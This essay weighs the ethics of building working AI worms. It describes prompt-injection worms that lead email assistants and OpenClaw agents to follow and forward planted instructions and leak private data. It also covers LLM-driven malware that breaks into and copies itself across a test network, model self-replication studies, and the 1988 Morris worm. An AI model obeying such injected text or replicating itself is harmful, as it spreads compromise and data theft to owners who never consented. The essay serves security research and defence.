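# The Ethics of Building Working Self-Spreading Attacks to Demonstrate the Risks of AI Agents

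## Worms, AI agents and working demonstrations

A computer worm is a program or message that copies itself from one system to another without a person's help. Since 2024, several groups of security researchers have built worms that spread through artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or that use AI to break into other machines, and have run them in the laboratory to show that the danger is real. A working worm is harder to dismiss than a warning, but it is also a new means of attack. The ethical question is when the knowledge gained justifies building one.

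Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, trace the history of worms from the Internet worm of 1988 through Stuxnet, which hit industrial control systems in 2010, to WannaCry, whose makers demanded ransom from computer users in 2017. A worm differs from other malicious software, or malware, in that nobody has to pick the next victim. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, define a worm by this absence of human input. A Toronto team points out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that each victim after the first costs the attacker almost nothing. The same property is awkward for experimenters, because someone who tests an ordinary break-in chooses a target and can stop there, while someone who starts a worm depends on barriers put up beforehand.

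An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) connected to tools, so that it can act on computers as well as write. One example is OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines. It links a model to more than 50 messaging services and lets it run commands, browse the web and manage files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. Such an agent is open to worms because it acts with its owner's permissions, reads messages from strangers and, according to the same paper, does not reliably tell the owner's instructions from the strangers'.

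An open-weight model is an AI model whose maker has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The maker cannot control how people use their copies or switch those copies off.

### Two kinds of AI worm

Researchers use "AI worm" for two things. One is a message that spreads through AI assistants, each of which reads it, follows its instructions and sends it on. The other is malware that uses a model to choose its actions as it moves from machine to machine.

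Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988, was an email designed to spread between AI email assistants, which draft a user's replies using a model and a store of earlier mail. Its text led an assistant to copy it into new emails, along with private information from the user's other messages. Stav Cohen and Ben Nassi of the Technion in Israel built the worm with Ron Bitton of the software company Intuit; Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, also lists Cornell Tech among the institutions. In the 2024 tests, about one in five of the emails that the model wrote compromised a new assistant.

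Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email assistant instead of using a company's product, and fed it archived messages, mainly from the bankrupt energy firm Enron, "to avoid unleashing a worm into the wild". They reported the findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain, a maker of tools for building AI applications, through the companies' programmes for reporting security flaws. They also put their code and data online so that others could repeat the work. They attributed the fault to how developers wire such assistants together, not to the companies' models, so it was rather unclear who should fix it.

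The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, a leading venue in the field. By then the worm had been renamed RAGworm, and the paper's subtitle referred to preventing the spread of worms instead of "unleashing" them. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) gives a faster rate than before, with each infected assistant compromising 20 others within one to three days. This result comes from an experiment with email assistants and does not carry over directly to a commercial service with its own filters.

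AgentWorm, first reported in March 2026 as ClawWorm, is also a message, but it targeted software that people actually use. Researchers at Peking University and four other universities in China and Singapore installed unmodified copies of OpenClaw on their own machines, inside an isolated private network. They ran 2,250 trials with five different language models behind the agents. In 63% of trials, the agent kept the worm's instructions, carried them out and passed them on. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model. In separate tests, the researchers followed chains of infection for up to five hops from agent to agent, and the average chain lasted between 3.0 and 4.8 hops depending on the route. An adapted version also worked in 57% of trials on a second, independently written agent program.

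The most useful finding may be about defence. OpenClaw already ships with a setting that confines the agent's actions to a throwaway compartment, and with that setting on, the worm failed every time. Zhang and colleagues then read 82 OpenClaw configuration files that users had posted publicly. Not one had it switched on. (Counting the files needed no worm, of course; checking that the setting works did need an attack to check it against.)

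Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to move more slowly and fail more often than theirs did, because real message channels carry a lot of other traffic, people may notice a suspicious request, and some owners change the default settings. They reported the flaws to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper. They say that they are withholding the parts that would make the attack much easier to repeat, and that they will agree on the extent of any release with the developers after repairs. But they also list a minimal implementation among the materials they have made public, which is consistent with that statement only if the public code leaves out the withheld parts.

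The two experiments show that a demonstration can be made more realistic without being less cautious. Cohen and colleagues gave up realism by writing their own target, and Zhang and colleagues describe such earlier work as confined to "toy sandboxes". AgentWorm was more realistic and still touched no one else's computer, because OpenClaw is open-source and researchers can install the real software on their own machines. Outsiders cannot do this with an assistant that runs only on a company's servers, so they must imitate it or ask the company for permission to test it.

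Malware that uses a model is a different problem. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods that its author chose in advance. The Toronto worm of June 2026 instead used a model to work out a way into each machine it met. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reports that its makers ran it in an isolated virtual environment with a model that anyone can download. The potential victims need not own an AI assistant, and CleverHans Lab, the group behind the work, mentions laptops and cameras. Someone who finds a flaw in OpenClaw can warn its developers, who can repair it. But when the worm runs on an open-weight model, warning the model's maker does nothing about the copies already downloaded, so the owners of all the machines it might enter have to defend them.

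Both kinds of experiment are dual-use research, meaning their results can help both defenders and attackers. Often the same publication helps both. Cohen and colleagues released the code for Morris II along with a filter that, in their 2024 tests, caught every worm message and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Developers can install the filter, but attackers can study the worm and practise getting past the filter.

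### Worms that criminals have released

Criminals were spreading worms through the software supply chain during these experiments. In September 2025 the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, described one called Shai-Hulud in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*. It had infected more than 500 packages on npm, the largest public library of ready-made JavaScript code. The worm searched programmers' systems for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. It was a conventional worm that spread using stolen credentials and did not need a model's reasoning.

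The Shai-Hulud worm has kept coming back. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* covers a variant from August 2026. A month later, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the security firm Aikido had found an already documented version of the code in four new package releases, after a gap of 111 days.

Attackers do not need academics to teach them that worms work, which weakens the complaint that a laboratory demonstration gives them the idea. But the code found in September was already known to defenders, and somebody had reused it. Working worm code can be reused long after it first circulates, so researchers have reason to be careful with any code they write.

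### From written argument to release

A researcher can warn people about AI worms without building one. Demonstrations fall on a rough five-step scale, based on how much of the attack runs: a written argument, a test of individual abilities, a simulation, a working worm in a sealed network, and release on other people's systems.

A written argument can describe the risk of AI-enabled worms without anyone running one. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI, an AI policy research institute, asked experts how likely a very damaging worm was in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more roughly tripled if the relevant AI capability became widely available, and expected yearly damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses the uncertainty. A survey like this gives an idea of how much damage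 a worm could do, but it can't establish that the attack works.

In a test of single abilities, a model attempts each part of the job separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a test of this kind, for the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 86 tasks covering four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the place that holds them, installing the model on new computers, and staying there. A model may pass such tests but still be unable to do the whole job. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, at the AI company Anthropic, found that small models could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models managed the full sequence in simplified tests.

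A simulation calculates how an attack would spread without letting it spread. Zhang and colleagues simulated 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others, using success rates from their laboratory trials. Infection settled at 95 to 97% of the population when owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents in each round, and at 37 to 58% when they cleaned up half. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. With one contact per agent and half the infections cleaned up each round, the outbreak died out. The researchers also expect the success rates they used to be too high for the real world.

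The next step is a working demonstration, an attack that runs and spreads in an experiment. Morris II, AgentWorm and the Toronto worm are all examples, though Morris II is closer to a simulation than the other two because the researchers built its email assistants themselves. The last step is release, which means letting a worm run on systems whose owners have not agreed to it. Shai-Hulud was a release, as was the worm that Robert Morris Jr. released from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988.

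People may call a worm "live" at either of the last two steps, because its code really runs or because it is loose on the Internet. In Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads a nonprofit for machine-learning security, says that the Toronto worm should be a wake-up call as the 1988 worm was. It is reasonable to compare the two as warnings, but they are very different ethically because the Toronto worm stayed on machines set aside for it, while the 1988 worm ran on computers without their owners' consent.

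A worm tested in a sealed network might escape, or somebody might copy it from the published work. Good engineering and restraint in publishing can reduce both risks. Releasing a worm onto other people's computers wrongs the owners immediately, even if it does no damage, because somebody has used their property for an experiment without asking. Better containment doesn't answer that objection, because a released worm isn't contained.

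### Who has something at stake

Researchers stand to gain knowledge, publications and attention, and the last two give them a reason to prefer dramatic demonstrations. They also carry the legal and professional risk if something goes wrong. The owners of exposed systems, such as the people running those 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, want to hear of a flaw before criminals do, preferably with a fix available. Defenders, including software developers and security firms, need enough detail to test their protections, but attackers can use the same detail. The public has the most diffuse stake, since people depend on computers they don't own or maintain and would bear much of the damage that GovAI's experts tried to estimate.

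Zhang and colleagues are unusual in setting out who bears the risks and who benefits. They say the risks fall mainly on the researchers, inside an isolated experiment, while the benefits go to defenders, developers and users. That is fair for the experiment itself, but it leaves out what happens after publication, when an attacker may learn something from the paper and harm a system owner who has never heard of it. Their decision to withhold parts of the attack makes sense only because of that risk.

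Whether researchers are justified in building a working worm therefore depends on four questions. The first is whether the worm is necessary, or whether they could have learned the same thing by a less dangerous method, such as a test of single abilities or a simulation. The second is what measures contain the worm within its test network, and how anyone knows that they will hold. The third is who has the standing to approve the experiment, when most of the people it might harm have no part in it. The fourth is what the researchers should publish once the worm has run, and who may have the code.

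## The Internet worm of 1988 and the people who never agreed to the risk

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University when he started writing a worm in October 1988. He wanted to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. On 2 November he released the worm onto the Internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

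Morris meant the worm to spread widely and go unnoticed, taking up little of each machine's time. It copied itself much faster than he expected, and machines around the country slowed down or crashed. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a timetable for the University of Utah, where the computer science department's main machine became unusable 77 minutes after infection. A colleague killed every copy he could find. Twenty minutes later the machine was overloaded again, and he shut it down.

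When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the message went out at 3:34 in the morning but took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had overloaded the network. Seeley adds that administrators fighting the worm had shut down a gateway on the message's route. The delay mattered because the message described a way in that Berkeley's first repair did not cover. Programmers there sent out that repair about two hours after Morris's friend posted the warning, but it fixed only the mail program, and the worm got back into machines that had it. Berkeley did not send out a repair for the second way in until that evening.

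The worm reached universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Nobody knows the total. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites a Harvard researcher's estimate of between $100,000 and $10 million.

The usual count of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. GAO explains that someone at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that share to the whole Internet, which had about 60,000 computers. But MIT may have had a larger share of vulnerable machines than other places. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

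In July 1989 a grand jury indicted Morris on one felony count. *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (Markoff, 1989) reported that it was the first indictment under that part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A jury convicted him the following January. The judge did not send him to prison, but put him on probation for three years, fined him $10,050 and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service. Morris also had to pay for his own supervision.

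### Why the limiter failed

Morris tried to limit the number of copies on each computer, because several would slow it down and give the worm away. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and was supposed to install itself only if the response was no. But an administrator could have protected a clean machine by making it respond yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

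A machine that answers yes *q* times before anyone restarts it ends up with about *q*/7 extra copies, so seven queries give about one extra copy and 70 give about ten. Restarting a machine killed the worm, and according to the Second Circuit, people typically shut their machines down every week or two. So the rule might have worked if each machine had received only a few queries a week.

They arrived much faster than that. According to Spafford's chronology, one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If every attempt had succeeded and received a yes answer, the rule would have added about 32 copies by then.

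The number of queries, *q*, also depended on the outbreak itself. Each copy searched for other machines, including ones that already had the worm, so more copies led to more queries, which in turn produced more copies. Morris had set the one-in-seven ratio, but he could not control *q*. A ratio of one in 70 would have cut the ten extra copies to one, but ten times as many queries would have brought the number back to ten.

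Seeley, who worked from a reconstruction of the program, describes the rule slightly differently from the court. In his account, one copy in seven skipped the check at random and never had to stop. He also found that a copy that lost the check kept working for some time before it quit. Orman (2003) notes in *The Morris Worm* that the check became less reliable as infections increased.

The security researcher Steve Bellovin says in Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth". I'd be a little kinder, since nobody had the figure he needed for the calculation.

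Orman points out that no one in 1988 knew how fast a worm could travel between Internet systems. The existing models of infection depended on how often people exchanged software, which most Internet sites rarely did. How well a limit written into a worm works depends on how well its author predicted the conditions the worm would encounter, and Morris could not check his prediction against a real network until he had released the worm.

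Morris also deliberately weakened the limit on copies per machine so that administrators could not use it to keep the worm out. Researchers working on their own machines have no such reason to weaken it and can use the strict rule. The worm also had no limit on the number of machines it could infect. Spafford found nothing in the code that could halt the spread, and Orman notes that the worm had no way to trace its own progress, so Morris could neither follow his experiment nor end it.

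### "It exposed flaws nobody would fix"

Morris's lawyers argued at his trial that he should not be punished, because the worm had done good by exposing security flaws. Many people on the Internet had already said much the same. Spafford, a computer scientist who analysed the worm at Purdue University and decided to withhold its source code, wrote the fullest reply in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1990). The defence he was answering consists of four claims: that Morris intended a demonstration, that a quieter report would have failed, that the worm got the flaws fixed, and that the benefit outweighed the harm to other people.

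Morris's intention is uncertain. The appeals court accepted that he wanted to expose poor security, but Spafford writes that the testimony at the trial did not support this. The Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris* reports that he apologised in 2008 and explained that he had wanted to estimate the size of the Internet. According to *New York Times on the Morris Trial* (1990), his lawyer planned to show the jury a video of him lecturing, to present him as a supporter of computer security. He may well have been one, but he hid where the worm came from and made it hard to detect. Those are odd choices for a demonstration, because people who never notice a worm learn nothing from it unless its author comes forward.

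Spafford is sure that people would have listened to a report from Morris. Morris was well known at several universities and companies, and only a month before releasing the worm he had reported a flaw in a file-transfer program called ftp. News of that flaw spread quickly, and an official fix was available within weeks. Morris could also have shown people the problem in person. Schaefer (1990), in *Classmate testifies he watched Morris develop `worm'*, reports that a fellow student testified to watching Morris break into an MIT computer five days before the release.

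The defence has better evidence than Spafford allows. Seeley reports that an administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote to Berkeley in 1988 about one of the flaws the worm later used, after students broke in through a similar one. Berkeley did not appreciate how serious it was. The ftp case is also less reassuring than it looks. GAO describes an ftp flaw, apparently the same one, and says Berkeley sent out a repair in October 1988. Other vendors had not issued theirs when intruders used the flaw to enter several sites in November and December. Berkeley would probably have listened to a report from Morris, but the report would not have protected everybody.

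The worm did not protect everybody either. GAO found that more than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two software flaws it had exploited. One large vendor explained that each repair meant preparing about a dozen versions for different machines, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Many sites had no one who could install a repair anyway, because they relied on a vendor to maintain their systems or on a researcher who looked after the computers part-time. Spafford uses this point to dispute the claim that break-ins force people to improve their security, since a site that can't repair its software gains nothing from an attack. Anyone who thinks a report would fail because vendors are slow has the same reason to think the worm would fail.

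Spafford compares releasing the worm to setting fire to a shopping centre to draw attention to a fire hazard in one of its shops. The comparison exaggerates the damage, since the worm destroyed no files, but it fairly shows that bystanders lose too, as the other shopkeepers would. Spafford also argues convincingly that such a break-in is not harmless, because an administrator who finds an intruder cannot take the intruder's word that nothing has changed and has to check the whole system. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses from the worm at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its losses at $100,000, mostly in staff time.

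The release, which caused thousands of people to lose work, was also a poor experiment. Orman writes that nobody knows which of the worm's methods of spreading worked best, or how its speed within sites compared with its speed between them. Administrators were busy getting rid of it, and no one mapped its progress.

### What Cornell found, and what can be said for Morris

A Cornell commission investigated the worm, and *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarised its report for the university's newspaper. The commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found "reckless disregard" of what would probably follow. It did not think Morris had meant to destroy data or let the worm replicate uncontrollably. But it also found that he made only minimal efforts to stop the worm and told nobody in a position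 of responsibility about it, which is hard to excuse. That finding appears in *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (comer, 1989), a newsgroup copy of Meredith's article with the full list of findings.

The commission accepted that the worm had made people more aware of security, but called this "an accidental by-product" of the event and the media interest in it. It argued that society does not excuse burglary for making people think about locks. Someone assessing the worm's results should still count the added awareness as a benefit, but it does little to justify Morris's decision, because it was not his reason for releasing the worm.

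The most concrete benefit was the Computer Emergency Response Team, now CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. During the outbreak, users who found the worm did not know whom to tell. GAO reports that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the team in mid-November 1988 to coordinate emergency responses and share information about flaws and repairs. Spafford writes that the immediate trigger was a separate break-in on 29 November, so soon after the worm. The dates conflict, but both accounts give the worm some part in the decision.

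The worm is harder to credit with a general improvement in security. Orman thinks it was not heeded as a wake-up call, though people still call it one, as Gary McGraw did when he compared the Toronto worm to it. Work on firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, had begun before 1988, and she finds that the worm directly motivated little or none of it. The kind of programming error the worm exploited was still common 15 years later.

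The commission also found it hard to blame Morris for keeping quiet about the security flaws he had found. Universities and vendors disagreed about whether people should report flaws at all, since a report might help intruders, and Morris had worked with "no clear ground rules" and no clear guidance from his teachers. But this uncertainty was about reporting flaws. Cornell's computer science department had a written policy against computer abuse, and Morris had been given a copy. Researchers now have clearer rules on disclosure and some legal protection for good-faith work, but even in 1988 a student could know that he had no right to experiment on other people's computers.

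Spafford later softened towards Morris. In 2003 he wrote that sparing Morris prison was "probably a correct decision", given how much worse other attackers had done since. In Computerwoche he says that the penalty was too harsh, that a misdemeanour charge might have been better and that Morris should even be considered for a pardon. Morris had been contrite and had never tried to profit from the worm. Spafford can hold these views without changing his mind about the release, since a person can do something plainly wrong and still deserve a light punishment.

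### Judging the act or its results

Spafford proposes to judge a break-in by the act itself, regardless of its effect, and to ask whether it would be sensible and proper if everyone did it. He imagines a government beheading a hundred randomly chosen smokers on live television. Hundreds of thousands of others might give up smoking, and the executions might save more lives than they took, but almost everyone would still condemn them. He also objects that judging by results is impractical, because we can't know all the effects of an act when we have to decide on it.

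A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, can answer the practical objection. We can weigh the likely effects of an act by their probability without knowing every effect in advance, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug. Spafford himself relies on results. His test rules out acts whose results would be "obviously unpleasant or dangerous in the large", so applying it means predicting what would happen if many people did the same. He also accepts that breaking into a computer might be the right thing to do in an emergency, to get medical data that would save someone's life. He says the break-in would still be unethical but would prevent a greater wrong. It is hard to see how he could tell which wrong is greater without comparing the results.

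The smokers are a harder problem for the consequentialist, who can reply that public executions would spread so much fear that they would do more harm than good, but this makes the wrong done to the hundred victims depend on how everyone else reacts. Most of us think the victims have a complaint of their own. The owners of the infected computers have the same kind of complaint, though a far smaller one, and a general benefit to Internet security does not answer it.

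Morris was wrong to release the worm under either approach. A consequentialist would compare the release with its alternatives, and Morris could have reported the flaws and demonstrated them privately with almost no harm to anyone. The approaches would differ if vendors had ignored repeated reports, criminals were about to find the flaw, and a researcher believed that a mild worm would frighten people into repairing it. Spafford would still forbid the release unless there was an emergency. A consequentialist might allow it if the researcher's forecast was reliable.

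The 1988 worm is a good reason to distrust such forecasts. Morris was a capable programmer who apparently intended no damage and had thought about how to limit his worm, but he was badly wrong about how fast it would spread. Underestimating the spread is also a worse error than overestimating it, because strangers have to deal with the consequences, while overestimating it only makes the experiment dull. GAO cites experts who said that a slightly altered version of the worm could have erased files. A consequentialist who takes this seriously should adopt a firm rule against release, even while rejecting Spafford's argument for that rule.

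### Consent on a shared network

Morris argued on appeal that he had at most exceeded his authority. His legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley entitled him to send mail to other computers on the network. The court disagreed because, instead of sending mail, he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other people's machines, including machines where, in the trial judge's words, he had "no account and no authority, express or implied". The court also held that the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause a loss.

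The same reasoning applies outside the law. Someone who connects a computer to a network agrees to receive mail and probably knows an attack is possible, but knowing about a risk does not give anyone else permission to impose it. Spafford compares blaming the worm's victims to blaming a woman for an arson attack on her house because she did not build it of fireproof metal.

Morris could not realistically have asked everyone. Each site controlled its own computers, and GAO found that no organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole, so nobody could have agreed on behalf of all the owners. He also could not claim that they would have agreed if asked, because he expected some administrators to try to keep the worm out and wrote the one-in-seven rule for that reason.

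Even owners of secure machines could not avoid the experiment. The worm could not infect the computers it attacked at the University of Pennsylvania, but their logs recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours. The flood of traffic also stopped email at many sites, and nearly a month later some sites had still not reconnected their computers to the Internet. Asking for consent only from the owners of machines a worm is likely to infect would therefore leave out many of the people it affects.

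The case gives strong grounds for ruling out release without consent, even when the flaws are real and the author means well. We can learn much less from it about a worm that runs only on machines whose owners have agreed. Spafford objects to releasing a worm into "an unsupervised environment", but one alternative he recommends is a demonstration, which he says experts would have listened to if Morris had offered it. Even a test on a few connected machines might have shown Morris that his limiter was too weak.

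Spafford's question about what would happen if everyone did the same still applies to sealed experiments. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of letting a worm escape, which a single laboratory might find acceptable. If a hundred laboratories each ran one, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%. People outside would then face a substantial risk they had not agreed to, even though every owner inside the laboratories had given permission. We cannot infer from Morris's case how small the chance of escape should be, because he never tried to contain his worm.

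## What a working AI worm can prove

Researchers who run a worm only on their own machines do not use strangers' computers as Morris did, but they still create some risk that it will escape or that somebody will copy it, so they need a good reason to run it. The usual justification has four premises: people disagree about how serious the threat of AI worms is, mistaken beliefs about it are harmful, a working worm settles the disagreement, and settling it leads to better defences.

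The Toronto worm of June 2026 is a good test of this argument because its makers built it to settle a particular dispute, whether small open-weight AI models are too weak and unreliable to matter. CleverHans Lab explains that people had dismissed these models on those grounds, while public discussion concentrated on the largest ones.

### The dispute over small models

Many experts assumed that open-weight models were not powerful enough to drive a self-replicating worm, according to *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. Published tests gave some support to this assumption, which the team set out to test. Black and colleagues tried five leading models on RepliBench and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the component tasks and were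 improving quickly. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues (2025) put all 17 models they assessed in a "green zone" for cyberattacks because none completed an attack from start to finish against state-of-the-art defences.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported more worrying evidence. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 models the same tools and ten attempts each, told them to copy themselves and left them to work out how. Eleven models succeeded in making a copy that ran separately from the original and could do everything the original could. The success rate rose from 10% for a model small enough to run on a personal computer, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 70% for one with 123 billion.

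The Fudan trials tested whether models could copy themselves, not whether they could spread as a worm. The researchers gave each model access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in, and ended the trial once it had copied itself. But the trials do show why a model's failure to copy itself doesn't prove that it can't. A model that can copy itself one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been capable of it. A model can also fail because the researchers gave it poor tools. Pan and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported minimal risk from their own models, did not publish enough about their tools for anyone to check for this.

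The best reason to build a working attack is that a single success shows it is possible, while any number of failures would leave the question open.

### What a mistaken belief costs

GovAI estimates that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017, and that NotPetya, another worm that made its victims' data unusable that year, caused about $10 billion. Both could have done more damage, because WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. GovAI thinks the worst versions of these attacks could have cost something like $100 billion.

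It is less clear that mistaken beliefs caused the damage. A patch for the flaw that both worms exploited had been available for months. Some owners who had not installed it probably underestimated the danger, and a demonstration might have helped them. Others, like many sites in 1988, may have had old equipment or nobody to install the patch, and a demonstration would not have helped them.

Better evidence of a risk is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a company could lose $10 million to a worm next year and could remove the risk for $500,000. It should pay if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5%. Evidence that raises its estimate from 3% to 10% is therefore valuable. Evidence that raises it from 1% to 3% makes no difference, nor does a rise from 10% to 30%, because the company should already have paid. An exaggerated demonstration can do harm by persuading a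 company to spend $500,000 removing a 1% risk, when that protection is worth only $100,000.

Experts may have been underestimating the threat. GovAI asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits", the rare and powerful kind of break-in method behind WannaCry. The median forecast was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction. GovAI now considers both dates conservative because of the hacking ability of a new AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which people discovered without having to build a worm.

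### Fifteen weeks on a sealed network

Jonas Guan's Toronto team built FakeCorp, a network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) representing the kinds of servers, workstations and smaller connected devices that a company might own. The worm used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did not retrain the model, but they added software that gave it relevant information, recorded its discoveries and let it act on other machines.

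They started one copy of the worm on one machine, left it alone for seven days, and did this 15 times. The averages were:

| What the worm did | Machines, out of 33 | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took over the machine | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy there | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm took over 70% of the network, not the 73.8% given in the paper. The paper's figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which is the share of machines with an identified weakness that the worm took over.

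The worm was good at finding weaknesses but much worse at exploiting them. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the attack code it wrote. It made up for this by retrying, since later copies could attack machines that earlier copies had failed to enter. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 69% of the time. But the machines differed in difficulty, and the spread slowed as the easier ones ran out.

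The AI worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is very slow for a worm. The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, without the explosive growth that surprised Morris. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published information about these flaws, the worm took full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, this information included instructions for exploiting the flaws. The result shows that a small model can follow instructions published after its training, which is worrying for anyone who takes weeks to install a patch. It is weaker evidence that the model could devise an attack from a warning without such instructions.

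The researchers also checked their counts with separate programs, which inspected the machines to confirm that the worm had taken them over and was running there. They did not rely on the worm's logs because it could alter its own code on a captured machine. A theoretical argument could not have produced these rates or shown where attempts failed.

The team's experiment shows that a small, free model can run a worm that spreads through a network of different machines.

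### How much the result leaves open

The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Real networks have weak machines too, but no one makes sure that every machine is weak. If only one machine in ten had a weakness, and the worm still took over 70% of the weak ones, it would have captured about two machines instead of 23. It might have done even worse, because it would have spent time on machines it could not enter and had fewer places to attack from.

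All 15 runs of the experiment used the same network design, so they show how much the worm's success varied from one week to another on FakeCorp, but not how much it would vary from one company to another.

FakeCorp also had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and every machine on its network could reach every other. Guan and colleagues present their results as a challenge to several earlier assessments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. But both findings can be true, because Chen's models failed against state-of-the-art defences and the Toronto worm never faced any.

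The worm also had help copying itself. The model kept making mistakes when installing its own software on a new machine, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the job. It then succeeded on 88% of the machines it had taken over. A criminal could write similar tools, so this does not undermine the claim that AI worms are possible. But the 88% describes the model and its tools together, so we should not compare it with the Fudan results, where the models had to work out the installation themselves.

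The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests on two experiments. The team had only 30 graphics processors, so in the main runs all the copies ran the model on a shared pool of them. In a smaller test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines reached, because a copy that fails to set up its own model can use one already running elsewhere, but they accept that the pool may have made the worm look faster. Their argument seems fair, but none of the week-long runs tested the whole cycle, in which the worm spreads using models it has set up on captured machines.

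The experiment could also understate the danger, because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and a criminal probably would. This made no difference on FakeCorp, which had no defenders. On a real network, defenders would hinder the worm and hiding would help it. The experiment provides no way to estimate which effect would be larger, so 20.4 machines can't be treated as either a best or a worst case.

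Guan and colleagues acknowledge all this, but respond that the limitations concern how mature this prototype is and that the threat exists regardless. I think they are right if they mean that such a worm can exist, but some of their public statements go further. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told the New York Times that "you have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". His own group, CleverHans Lab, writes that even basic segmentation, which divides a network so that a captured machine can reach only some of the others, would substantially limit the worm's reach. The lab's statement is much more plausible than Papernot's, and the two are hard to reconcile.

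The experiment also leaves a larger disagreement unresolved. GovAI argues that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is the difficulty of developing an elite exploit, one that works against widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Guan and colleagues respond to a similar emphasis on newly discovered flaws by pointing out that most real attacks use known flaws, careless settings and unpatched software. Who is right depends largely on how many machines have these ordinary weaknesses and how many of those machines a worm can reach. The experiment could not measure either number, because FakeCorp's designers had set both in advance.

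### How other experts took it

Outside experts mostly accepted the result but disagreed about how much it mattered. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thinks it shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would work reliably against a company with even minimal defences, and he says basic monitoring could detect some of the worm's activity.

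Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University calls the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because the same has been true of malicious code for decades. But he defends the experiment itself, arguing that academics should study a real threat under controlled conditions before criminals build it.

Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology was more alarmed, and supplied the article's title. He is right that no single repair would stop a worm that can look for another way in. But repairs still help, because each weakness an owner removes leaves the worm with fewer ways in. On average it failed to take over about ten of FakeCorp's machines, even though all of them had a planted weakness. Hutchins recommends prompt repairs, strong passwords and two-factor authentication, much as he would against any other attack.

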